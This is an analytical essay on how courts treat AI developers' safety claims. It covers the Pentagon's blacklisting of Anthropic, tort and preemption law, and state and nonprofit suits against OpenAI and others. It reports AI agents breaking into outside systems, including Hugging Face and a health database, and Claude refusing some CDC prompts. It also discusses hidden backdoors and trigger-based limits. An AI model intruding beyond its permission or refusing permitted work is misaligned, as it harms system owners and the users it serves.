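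British judges ask whether a decision was lawful, fair and rational, and they defer more to the decision-maker on scientific questions. In *Mott*, a man who trapped salmon in the Severn estuary challenged strict limits on his catch. A judge found the Environment Agency's scientific reasoning irrational, but in 2016 the Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that courts should allow an "enhanced margin of appreciation" for complex scientific and predictive judgments. Two years later, when the agency's science was no longer at issue, the fisherman won compensation in the UK Supreme Court because the limits had made his fishing rights almost worthless.

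## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and in 2026 two American courts ruled on the dispute. The government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of how a frontier model might behave. Unlike the later export order on Fable and Mythos, the Pentagon's decision was open to ordinary judicial review. A trial judge in San Francisco struck it down on August 27. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision under another statute, although the Pentagon gave much the same reasons for both.

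### Two limits and two designations

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations but kept those two.

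Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits partly by telling officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Developers seldom tell customers that their product is unfit for a use the customer wants. The claim put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk, which makes it more credible than a reassuring one would have been. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on February 24, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the military. He gave the company three days to accept his terms.

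Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations followed on March 3 under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
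|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on the Pentagon's national security systems | A 2018 law on federal purchases of information technology |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
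| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down | Two of three judges upheld the designation |

### The memorandum and the developer's answer

The Pentagon's whole rationale in the San Francisco case came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

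In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do any of this. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work supplied the missing technical detail in sworn declarations. They explained that once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To change how it behaves, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

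The Pentagon did not dispute this account. Its lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and told Lin that this had not been the Pentagon's "true concern". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon's remaining arguments were that Anthropic might hide something in a future version and that the department no longer trusted the company.

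Lin accepted nearly everything Anthropic said about its own technology, but she was not deferring to the company. The Pentagon runs Claude on its own systems, tests each version, and told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for signs of tampering. It was well placed to find a backdoor and did not claim to have found one. An undisputed claim deserves more belief when the other side had the means to dispute it. If a member of the public sued Anthropic and failed to rebut a claim about its internal tests, that failure would be much weaker evidence that the claim was true.

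Lin also had to justify reading the declarations, because they were not part of the agency's original record. She could look beyond the record for Anthropic's constitutional claims. For its APA claim, she used the declaration from the head of public sector only as background on technology that the record did not explain, and said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. The Pentagon had itself cited that declaration to describe its testing. It had also added to the record two declarations that Michael wrote after the decision.

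The Pentagon could have avoided some of this trouble by sending Anthropic its concerns before it acted. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin held that this violated the company's right to due process, because the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology works and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake. Earlier notice would also have given the Pentagon a chance to answer the company's evidence in the record.

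### Why Lin found the designation arbitrary

Lin then applied the *State Farm* test and found the Pentagon's reasons implausible and contrary to the evidence. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He had signed statements to that effect, but no document discussed any alternative, such as using ordinary procurement rules to remove Claude. The statements only repeated the words of the statute, which did not show that he had considered the question.

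She also found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, as the Supreme Court had found of the reasons given in the census case. One sign was that Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, while Michael's memorandum is dated the following Monday. The government relied on a case in which the Supreme Court had let officials start with a preferred outcome, but those officials had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Federal agencies had also worked with Anthropic for about two years without documenting any supply-chain concern about it.

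The Pentagon's explanation also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates to the model.

Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage, either. At the February meeting Hegseth had threatened, as an alternative, to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin admitted the email as evidence of bad faith although it was outside the record, but again said her conclusion did not depend on it.

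Beyond the APA, she held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors not to deal with the company. The government did not defend that order. But she rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

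### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

The D.C. Circuit had already refused, on April 8, to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The order did not settle who was right. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the judges as saying that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk.

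By the oral argument on May 19, the claim about remote shutdown mattered much less. Katsas suggested setting it aside and asked whether the Pentagon didn't still have a legitimate concern, because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might well announce new limits in the future.

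Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that without the shutdown theory, the government had only a fear that future versions might contain limits the Pentagon could not detect. According to Courthouse News, he argued that the Pentagon could address that fear less intrusively when deciding which new models to buy.

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected Anthropic's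 retaliation claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the opinion, the majority considered it the defense secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

Henderson dissented. Bloomberg reports that at the May argument she called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. If the statute requires a reason to suspect malice, the Pentagon had a very weak case, because it had never identified any attempt or plan by Anthropic to interfere with its operations.

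### What opacity can justify

Katsas worried that the model itself might shut down, whereas Michael had originally claimed that Anthropic would shut it down. Anthropic's declarations do not fully address Katsas's worry, because a model that nobody can alter from outside may still refuse an instruction as a result of how its developer trained it. Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

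Lin gave that incident little weight because the Pentagon used a version built for national security work and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Those are good reasons to doubt that the Pentagon would have the same trouble, but they don't rule it out. The Pentagon could have measured the risk by giving its version of Claude a few thousand realistic military requests and counting the refusals. It still would not know what the model would do in a situation nobody had thought to test.

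A deliberately hidden limit would be harder to find, because any developer could train a model to behave normally until it met a rare trigger. Suppose the Pentagon's tests would miss half of all hidden limits, whoever built the model. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an ordinary supplier would hide one, the risk of an undetected limit is 1 in 20,000. For that risk to be 1 in 200 with Anthropic, officials would have to think Anthropic 100 times more likely to hide one. The model's opacity explains why tests might miss a limit, but the difference in risk between the two suppliers comes entirely from a judgment about their motives.

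The Pentagon has specialists who make such judgments. Its counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, while the two disputed limits were already in force. The Pentagon's rules for section 3252 also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering and was negotiating against Anthropic, wrote it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but Lin noted that the rule had not changed. Michael's assessment replaced the favourable view that the Pentagon's specialists had reached of Anthropic's trustworthiness. Under the test that Fitzhenry and Canaparo borrow from Paul Ray, an agency earns deference only if it actually uses its expertise.

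Still, Anthropic's position gave the Pentagon some reason to treat it differently from other suppliers. A company that publicly opposes certain uses of its model may have a motive to build those objections into the next version. An early Lawfare analysis was very critical of the designation but accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. A cautious buyer might reasonably switch suppliers for that reason. It is much harder to see why the same concern justified formally labelling Anthropic a security risk, especially while the government was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model.

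### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts disagree partly because they applied different statutes. Lin applied a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and she read it as covering covert acts, not open disagreement about a contract. Section 4713 covers interference by "any person", and its definition of a risk includes manipulating how a product works as well as sabotaging it. A judge could therefore find that a supplier with firm views about how the military should use its model poses a risk under Section 4713 but not under the law Lin applied.

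The courts also examined the evidence differently. Lin asked what supported each of the Pentagon's technical claims. When the government argued that she should be "most deferential" to its predictions, a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*, she answered that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any reason to expect sabotage. Her approach is more useful for judging technical claims because it separated a false claim about remote access from a real but general concern about opaque models. If she had deferred to the memorandum, she would have accepted the false claim.

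The D.C. Circuit's decision makes most sense as a judgment about who should bear the risk of a mistake. If the Pentagon excludes a trustworthy supplier, the supplier loses money and the military uses a different model, but if it keeps an unreliable one, soldiers may die. Judges cannot easily compare those outcomes, and they know less about military operations than the Pentagon does. This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose its suppliers on limited evidence. It is a weaker argument for using a special blacklisting power, because Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

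Other panels of the same court had required more of the Pentagon that summer. On August 18, in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", the D.C. Circuit held that officials normally have to show a company their unclassified evidence and let it respond before they label it a security risk. They can skip this step only if they show a particular need for urgency. Lin relied heavily on that decision. Garcia (2026), writing for a D.C. Circuit panel, sent back part of a similar case brought by the drone maker DJI. Section 4713 has its own exception for urgent cases, so the majority's ruling for the Pentagon does not necessarily contradict the Hesai decision. But the Pentagon had negotiated with Anthropic for months before the matter became urgent.

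Reactions mostly followed people's views of the underlying dispute. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, agreed with Lin that national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the later ruling because the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Lin would have agreed that the Pentagon need not rely on such a supplier, since her order did not require it to buy anything.

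### Buyers, regulators and candid developers

Neither court reviewed a safety case or a regulator's decision to approve a model, and neither decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the military, not the company, should decide that, and never tried to prove Amodei wrong about Claude's reliability.

The government was also acting as a customer, which limits what the rulings mean for a safety regulator. A customer may turn down a product because it dislikes the seller's terms. A regulator that blocks a model takes it away from every other customer, and has to treat similar companies alike. If the regulator in the bioweapon example refused approval because the model was a black box, the developer would ask why it had approved a rival's equally opaque model. Distrust of the developer's attitude would be a poor answer. The regulator would need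 evidence about this model, such as a test the developer had refused to run or a result the developer could not explain.

The dispute may more directly affect what developers are willing to say. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. If a company can lose its place in the military supply chain over a warning like Amodei's, other developers may keep their doubts to themselves, and regulators will hear mostly reassuring claims.

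The D.C. Circuit majority would presumably reply that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's contract terms, not its opinions. But the two are hard to separate when a developer bases its terms on its opinion of its model. A developer could state its doubts and still sign a contract allowing every lawful use, leaving the customer to decide. That would protect its standing with the military, but it would mean selling a model for a job the developer believes the model cannot do safely.

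### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with precedent and with Lin's ruling.

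Full courts rarely rehear a panel's decision, but on November 20 Morse thought the D.C. Circuit probably would in this case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. In San Francisco, the government had appealed against the preliminary injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

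For now, one ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's decision still blocks the wider measures, including the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic.

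## Safety claims in lawsuits against developers

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached court because officials had made a decision that judges could review. Most people harmed by a frontier model would have no such decision to challenge, so they would have to sue the developer. No rule requires a judge or jury to defer to the developer's safety claims. But the person suing usually has the burden of proof, so a doubt that would defeat a safety case may help the developer win a lawsuit.

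### What a victim has to prove

Suppose the developer in the bioweapon example releases its model without agency approval, and an attacker uses the model while making a weapon. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure probably caused the injury.

The developer can use its report to answer both points. Running the test suggests that the developer took care, and the result, a rise in scores of only four points, suggests that the attacker could have succeeded without the model. Causation would be hard to prove even without the report. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI, let alone which model.

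The test was too small to rule out a gap above ten points. In a safety case, the developer would have to address that weakness, but in a lawsuit the victim has to show that the true gap was larger or that a reasonable developer would have run a better test. The victim's lawyers are not limited to an agency's record, as they would be in a challenge to an agency. If the judge lets the case go ahead, they can demand the test problems, the individual scores and the company's emails.

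Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the possible loss and P is how much the precaution would reduce its probability. Suppose that testing whether a model helps trained biologists would have cost $2 million and made a $10 billion attack less likely by one in 1,000. The test would have been worth $10 million, so skipping it was negligent. If it made the attack less likely by only one in 10,000, it was worth $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip it. Nobody knows these probabilities that precisely. A developer that says its model gives no meaningful help is in effect telling the jury that P is tiny.

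### Industry custom and the company's own rules

The developer would probably also argue that its rivals ran similar tests. Hand rejected that kind of argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

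A jury could therefore find that every frontier developer should have run tests with trained biologists, even if none did. But the radios in *The T.J. Hooper* were cheap and plainly worked, and the victim would need to identify a precaution that was just as available, such as the extra training that Clymer and colleagues recommend for drawing out a model's abilities. Industry custom matters more when a developer falls below it, since courts generally treat that as strong evidence of negligence.

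Courts treat formal standards in much the same way. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed court decisions about technologies from railways to digital platforms. They found that defendants almost never won just because they had followed a standard, and rarely lost just because they had broken one. Judges considered what a party was using the standard to prove, whether it covered the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. The two sides often argued about whether the jury should hear about the standard at all.

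Hurwitz and Lu expect judges to be especially cautious about AI standards, because companies and governments are writing them before engineers have agreed on practices or had much experience of accidents. They predict that courts will treat these standards as evidence, for example that a precaution was feasible, but not as safe harbours unless a legislature requires it. Their sample was fairly small, and they disclose that they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article. But their main finding fits a rule that courts have followed since *The T.J. Hooper*.

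A developer's safety framework is even weaker protection, because the developer wrote it. Staying below a ten-point limit proves little about reasonable care if the developer had no good reason for choosing ten. If the test had found a gap of 12 points and the developer had released the model anyway, the victim's lawyer would show the jury the framework. The victim might still lose, since courts are often reluctant to turn a company's internal rules into legal duties, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves a higher standard than the law requires.

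### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Many legal scholars think negligence is the wrong rule for AI. Some prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) offers a qualified defence of negligence. General-purpose models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. A developer that had to pay for all the harm but received only part of the benefit might hold back a model that was good for society overall. Under negligence, courts can take those wider benefits into account.

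Negligence also covers more of what a developer does than the rules on defective products. Those rules fit a sale to a customer, but a developer can also cause harm by storing a model badly or using it internally. For example, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during the company's own tests, when no customer was using them.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to change negligence law in two ways. Negligence law mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage, and he would extend it to financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be serious wrongdoing if a person did it, such as fraud. He would also borrow a "malfunction doctrine" from product liability cases, where a jury can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately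 expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

Under that rule, Hugging Face could prove that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems and leave OpenAI to explain its precautions. This seems fair, because OpenAI has most of the evidence and the jury could still decide that it had been careful. The rule might help the bioweapon victim less, because the attacker committed the crime. But the victim could use the developer's safety claim against it, arguing that the developer itself had told people what to expect when it announced that the model gave no meaningful help with weapons.

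### When an agency's approval blocks a lawsuit

Negligence is mostly state law, and federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. If it applies, a company can win because a federal agency approved its product, even if a jury would have found the company careless.

In 1996 a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, after his doctor had inflated it beyond the limit on its label. A federal statute barred states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that were "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute blocked the Riegels' lawsuit because the FDA had approved the catheter after a full safety review. Such reviews averaged 1,200 hours, and the manufacturer could not change the device in ways that affected safety without the FDA's permission.

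Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had held that the same statute did not bar a woman's lawsuit over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker only because it was substantially equivalent to an older device, a check that took about 20 hours on average. Most devices reach the market this way. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent and gave full approval to 32.

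The Court reached a different result for a drug in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. The Court upheld Levine's verdict by six votes to three, reasoning that Wyeth was responsible for its label at all times and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. It also noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, and that the agency had paid little attention to the choice of injection method.

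In June 2026 the Court sided with a manufacturer again, by seven votes to two, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient, glyphosate, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. The Court held that federal pesticide law blocked Durnell's claim. That law has a preemption clause much like the one for medical devices, and Monsanto could not add a cancer warning without the EPA's approval.

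Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, distinguished a 2005 case in which farmers complained about a pesticide's effectiveness. Those farmers could sue because the EPA had not reviewed effectiveness, but in this case it had reviewed the risk of cancer. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that federal law already forbade selling a pesticide without adequate warnings and that Missouri required nothing more. Under the statute, registering a pesticide is also no defence to breaking that rule.

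How thoroughly regulators check a product does not explain all of these results. The FDA reviews new drugs very thoroughly, yet Levine could sue, partly because Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs. At the argument in Durnell's case, his lawyer said that the FDA gets "a lot more rigorous, upfront data" than the EPA, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit*. His claim still failed, even though an appeals court had found in 2022 that the EPA's latest conclusion on glyphosate and cancer had too little support.

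But where Congress had written such a clause, the Court asked whether the agency had judged the safety question in dispute. If Congress ever creates a federal regulator for AI, it should build on that approach and give developers more protection the more thoroughly the regulator has checked their claims. A lawsuit is a second check on a company, so it should be blocked only if the regulator has actually examined the risk. If the regulator had run its own test with trained biologists, there would be a fair argument for blocking a suit over the risk it tested. If an official had only confirmed that the developer's report had all its headings, blocking the suit would defeat the victim's case even though no official had judged whether the safety claims were sound.

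The *Lohr* decision is a useful warning against approving a new model because it resembles the last one. Regulators would be tempted to do this because developers release new versions so often, but a new version may have abilities its predecessor lacked. Approval also needs to expire much sooner for AI models than for pesticides. Kavanaugh relied partly on the EPA's duty to review each pesticide every 15 years, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before then.

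Congress would also have to deal with developers that mislead the regulator. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that injured patients could not sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, because policing such fraud was the agency's job. A statute that shields developers of approved models from lawsuits should therefore let courts remove that protection if the developer withheld important results from the regulator.

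No federal statute now gives frontier developers this kind of protection. If the government's testing centre assessed a model's safeguards favourably, the developer could offer that assessment as evidence, but the jury could reject it. Hjelmaas expects companies in other industries with similar approval systems to rely on the *Durnell* decision (*SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). AI developers may well ask Congress for a similar approval system.

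### The states' claim that OpenAI misled the public

A developer can also face a lawsuit over the safety claim itself. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose risks it knew about.

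In a case like this, the state has to show that the company's statements or omissions would mislead ordinary customers about something important to them. Many state consumer laws let an attorney general win without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone, so an honest mistake may be less of an excuse than it is under California's SB 53. Courts usually forgive vague boasts, so a company risks little by saying it cares deeply about safety. It risks more by saying it blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, because a state can test that claim. Unfortunately, the precise claim is also much more useful to a regulator for the same reason.

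Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot coaches people to commit suicide, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls and protections for teenagers. Both could be right, because if ChatGPT handled 99.99 per cent of conversations about suicide well, it would still fail in 100 of every million. The court would have to decide what customers understood "safe" to mean and what OpenAI knew about the failures, so the company's internal records may matter more than its published tests.

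Developers could pay far more in these cases than for breaching an AI safety law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $1 billion. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI, Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. If OpenAI also settled, the cases could end before any judge ruled on its safety claims.

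The states also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI would then have the burden of proof, as in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues knew of no safety case that had established anything like this, so the order could amount to a ban. A judge might also think the order goes well beyond correcting what OpenAI told its customers about a chatbot.

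In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. The pause may be the most significant response to any of these lawsuits, but the only public evidence of it is OpenAI's own statement.

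### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

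- having AI systems build ever better versions of themselves
- creating AI that matches people at most mental tasks (artificial general intelligence) or far surpasses them (superintelligence)
- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that could slip out of their developers' control

The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or with people's use of their property.

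The opening of their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* consists mostly of incidents and the developers' own warnings. The groups quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors, two days before the suit, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The groups write that the defendants are, "unfortunately", "not wrong".

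Developers' warnings about AI are good evidence that they could foresee serious harm, as van der Merwe and colleagues argued in 2024 about the misuse of models. Courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it, and Anthropic would struggle to dismiss its chief executive's warnings as uninformed or alarmist.

These estimates are much weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Amodei's 25 per cent covers everything that might go wrong with AI, whoever builds it, and Altman made his remark before any of the models the suit would affect existed. The estimates are credible as sincere opinions because they hurt the companies' interests, but they did not come from tests. A judge who would not accept a chief executive's word that a model is safe should not accept the 25 per cent figure on his word either.

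The incidents cited in the lawsuits are better evidence. The groups say OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in only days later. They also allege that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and tried to hack a university library. If the groups can prove these events, they will have a good argument that the companies' containment has failed. That might justify an order to isolate tests properly, which is much narrower than an order to stop developing AI.

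One of several legal obstacles for the groups is that a private plaintiff can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may be able to meet this requirement.

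The groups will find it harder to show that all five practices are unlawful. Computer-crime laws cover hacking, but no statute forbids companies from building artificial general intelligence, so the groups need the judge to accept their nuisance argument or find the practice unfair. California courts can also decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy. The developers will probably say that the legislature considered frontier AI in SB 53 and chose to require safety frameworks and reports instead of imposing a ban. The groups can reply that SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

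Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers are doubtful about suing to prevent an AI catastrophe. Even a sympathetic judge would have to decide which models count as frontier models, what would make it safe to resume, and how to check that five companies had stopped.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no defence filed and no ruling as of November 13. It also mentions a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Developers may therefore face some plaintiffs who claim they moved too fast and others who claim they agreed to slow down.

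### Whether lawsuits make developers less candid

Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability is that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Society depends heavily on developers to find those risks, so he calls relying on lawsuits alone "in certain respects perverse".

Suppose a victim with a $1 billion claim would have a 30 per cent chance of winning if the developer had never tested for the danger, and an 80 per cent chance if the victim's lawyers found an alarming test result in its files. The result would add $500 million to what the developer could expect to pay, which gives it a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine might weaken that incentive. If the doctrine raised the victim's chance of winning without a test result to 60 per cent, an alarming result would add only $200 million.

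A clear, alarming test result creates legal risk mainly for a developer that ignores it, because fixing the problem may prevent the accident and the lawsuit. But many tests give ambiguous results. The DeepMind reviewers wanted developers to list the weakest parts of their own arguments. After an accident, a lawyer could read that list to a jury as proof that the company knew of the danger, even if releasing the model had been a sensible decision.

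Developers that say nothing about safety also face legal risks. The eight states are suing OpenAI partly for failing to disclose known risks, and a jury can find a company negligent for not running an obvious test. Anthropic had to describe important risks to investors before it sold them shares. These pressures do more to make developers disclose and act on risks they already know about than to make them look for new ones.

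So far, lawsuits show little sign of having silenced developers' public warnings. Anthropic published its account of the break-ins three months after Florida sued OpenAI, and its statement about insurance even later. But outsiders can't tell how many tests a company decided not to run. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules would fully solve this problem, and that government bodies or neutral experts must make sure developers investigate. If a regulator can order a test, a developer can't avoid learning the result by choosing not to run it.

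Lawmakers could also protect some kinds of candour directly. American courts generally don't let a victim use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Congress has gone further in medicine by protecting the confidential analyses of mistakes that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations. Injured patients usually cannot use those analyses in court, although they can still get their medical records.

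A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's frank discussion of its doubts with a regulator, while still letting victims obtain test results and records of what the model did. It should not cover the developer's public statements, because people rely on them when deciding whether to use a model.

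## How judges handle technical evidence they cannot assess alone

Judge Lin could accept Anthropic's account of its own technology because the Pentagon did not dispute it. When the two sides disagree, a judge with no scientific training has to decide which to believe, or at least which evidence a jury may hear. In 1976, two D.C. Circuit judges argued about whether judges should attempt this.

### Bazelon and Leventhal

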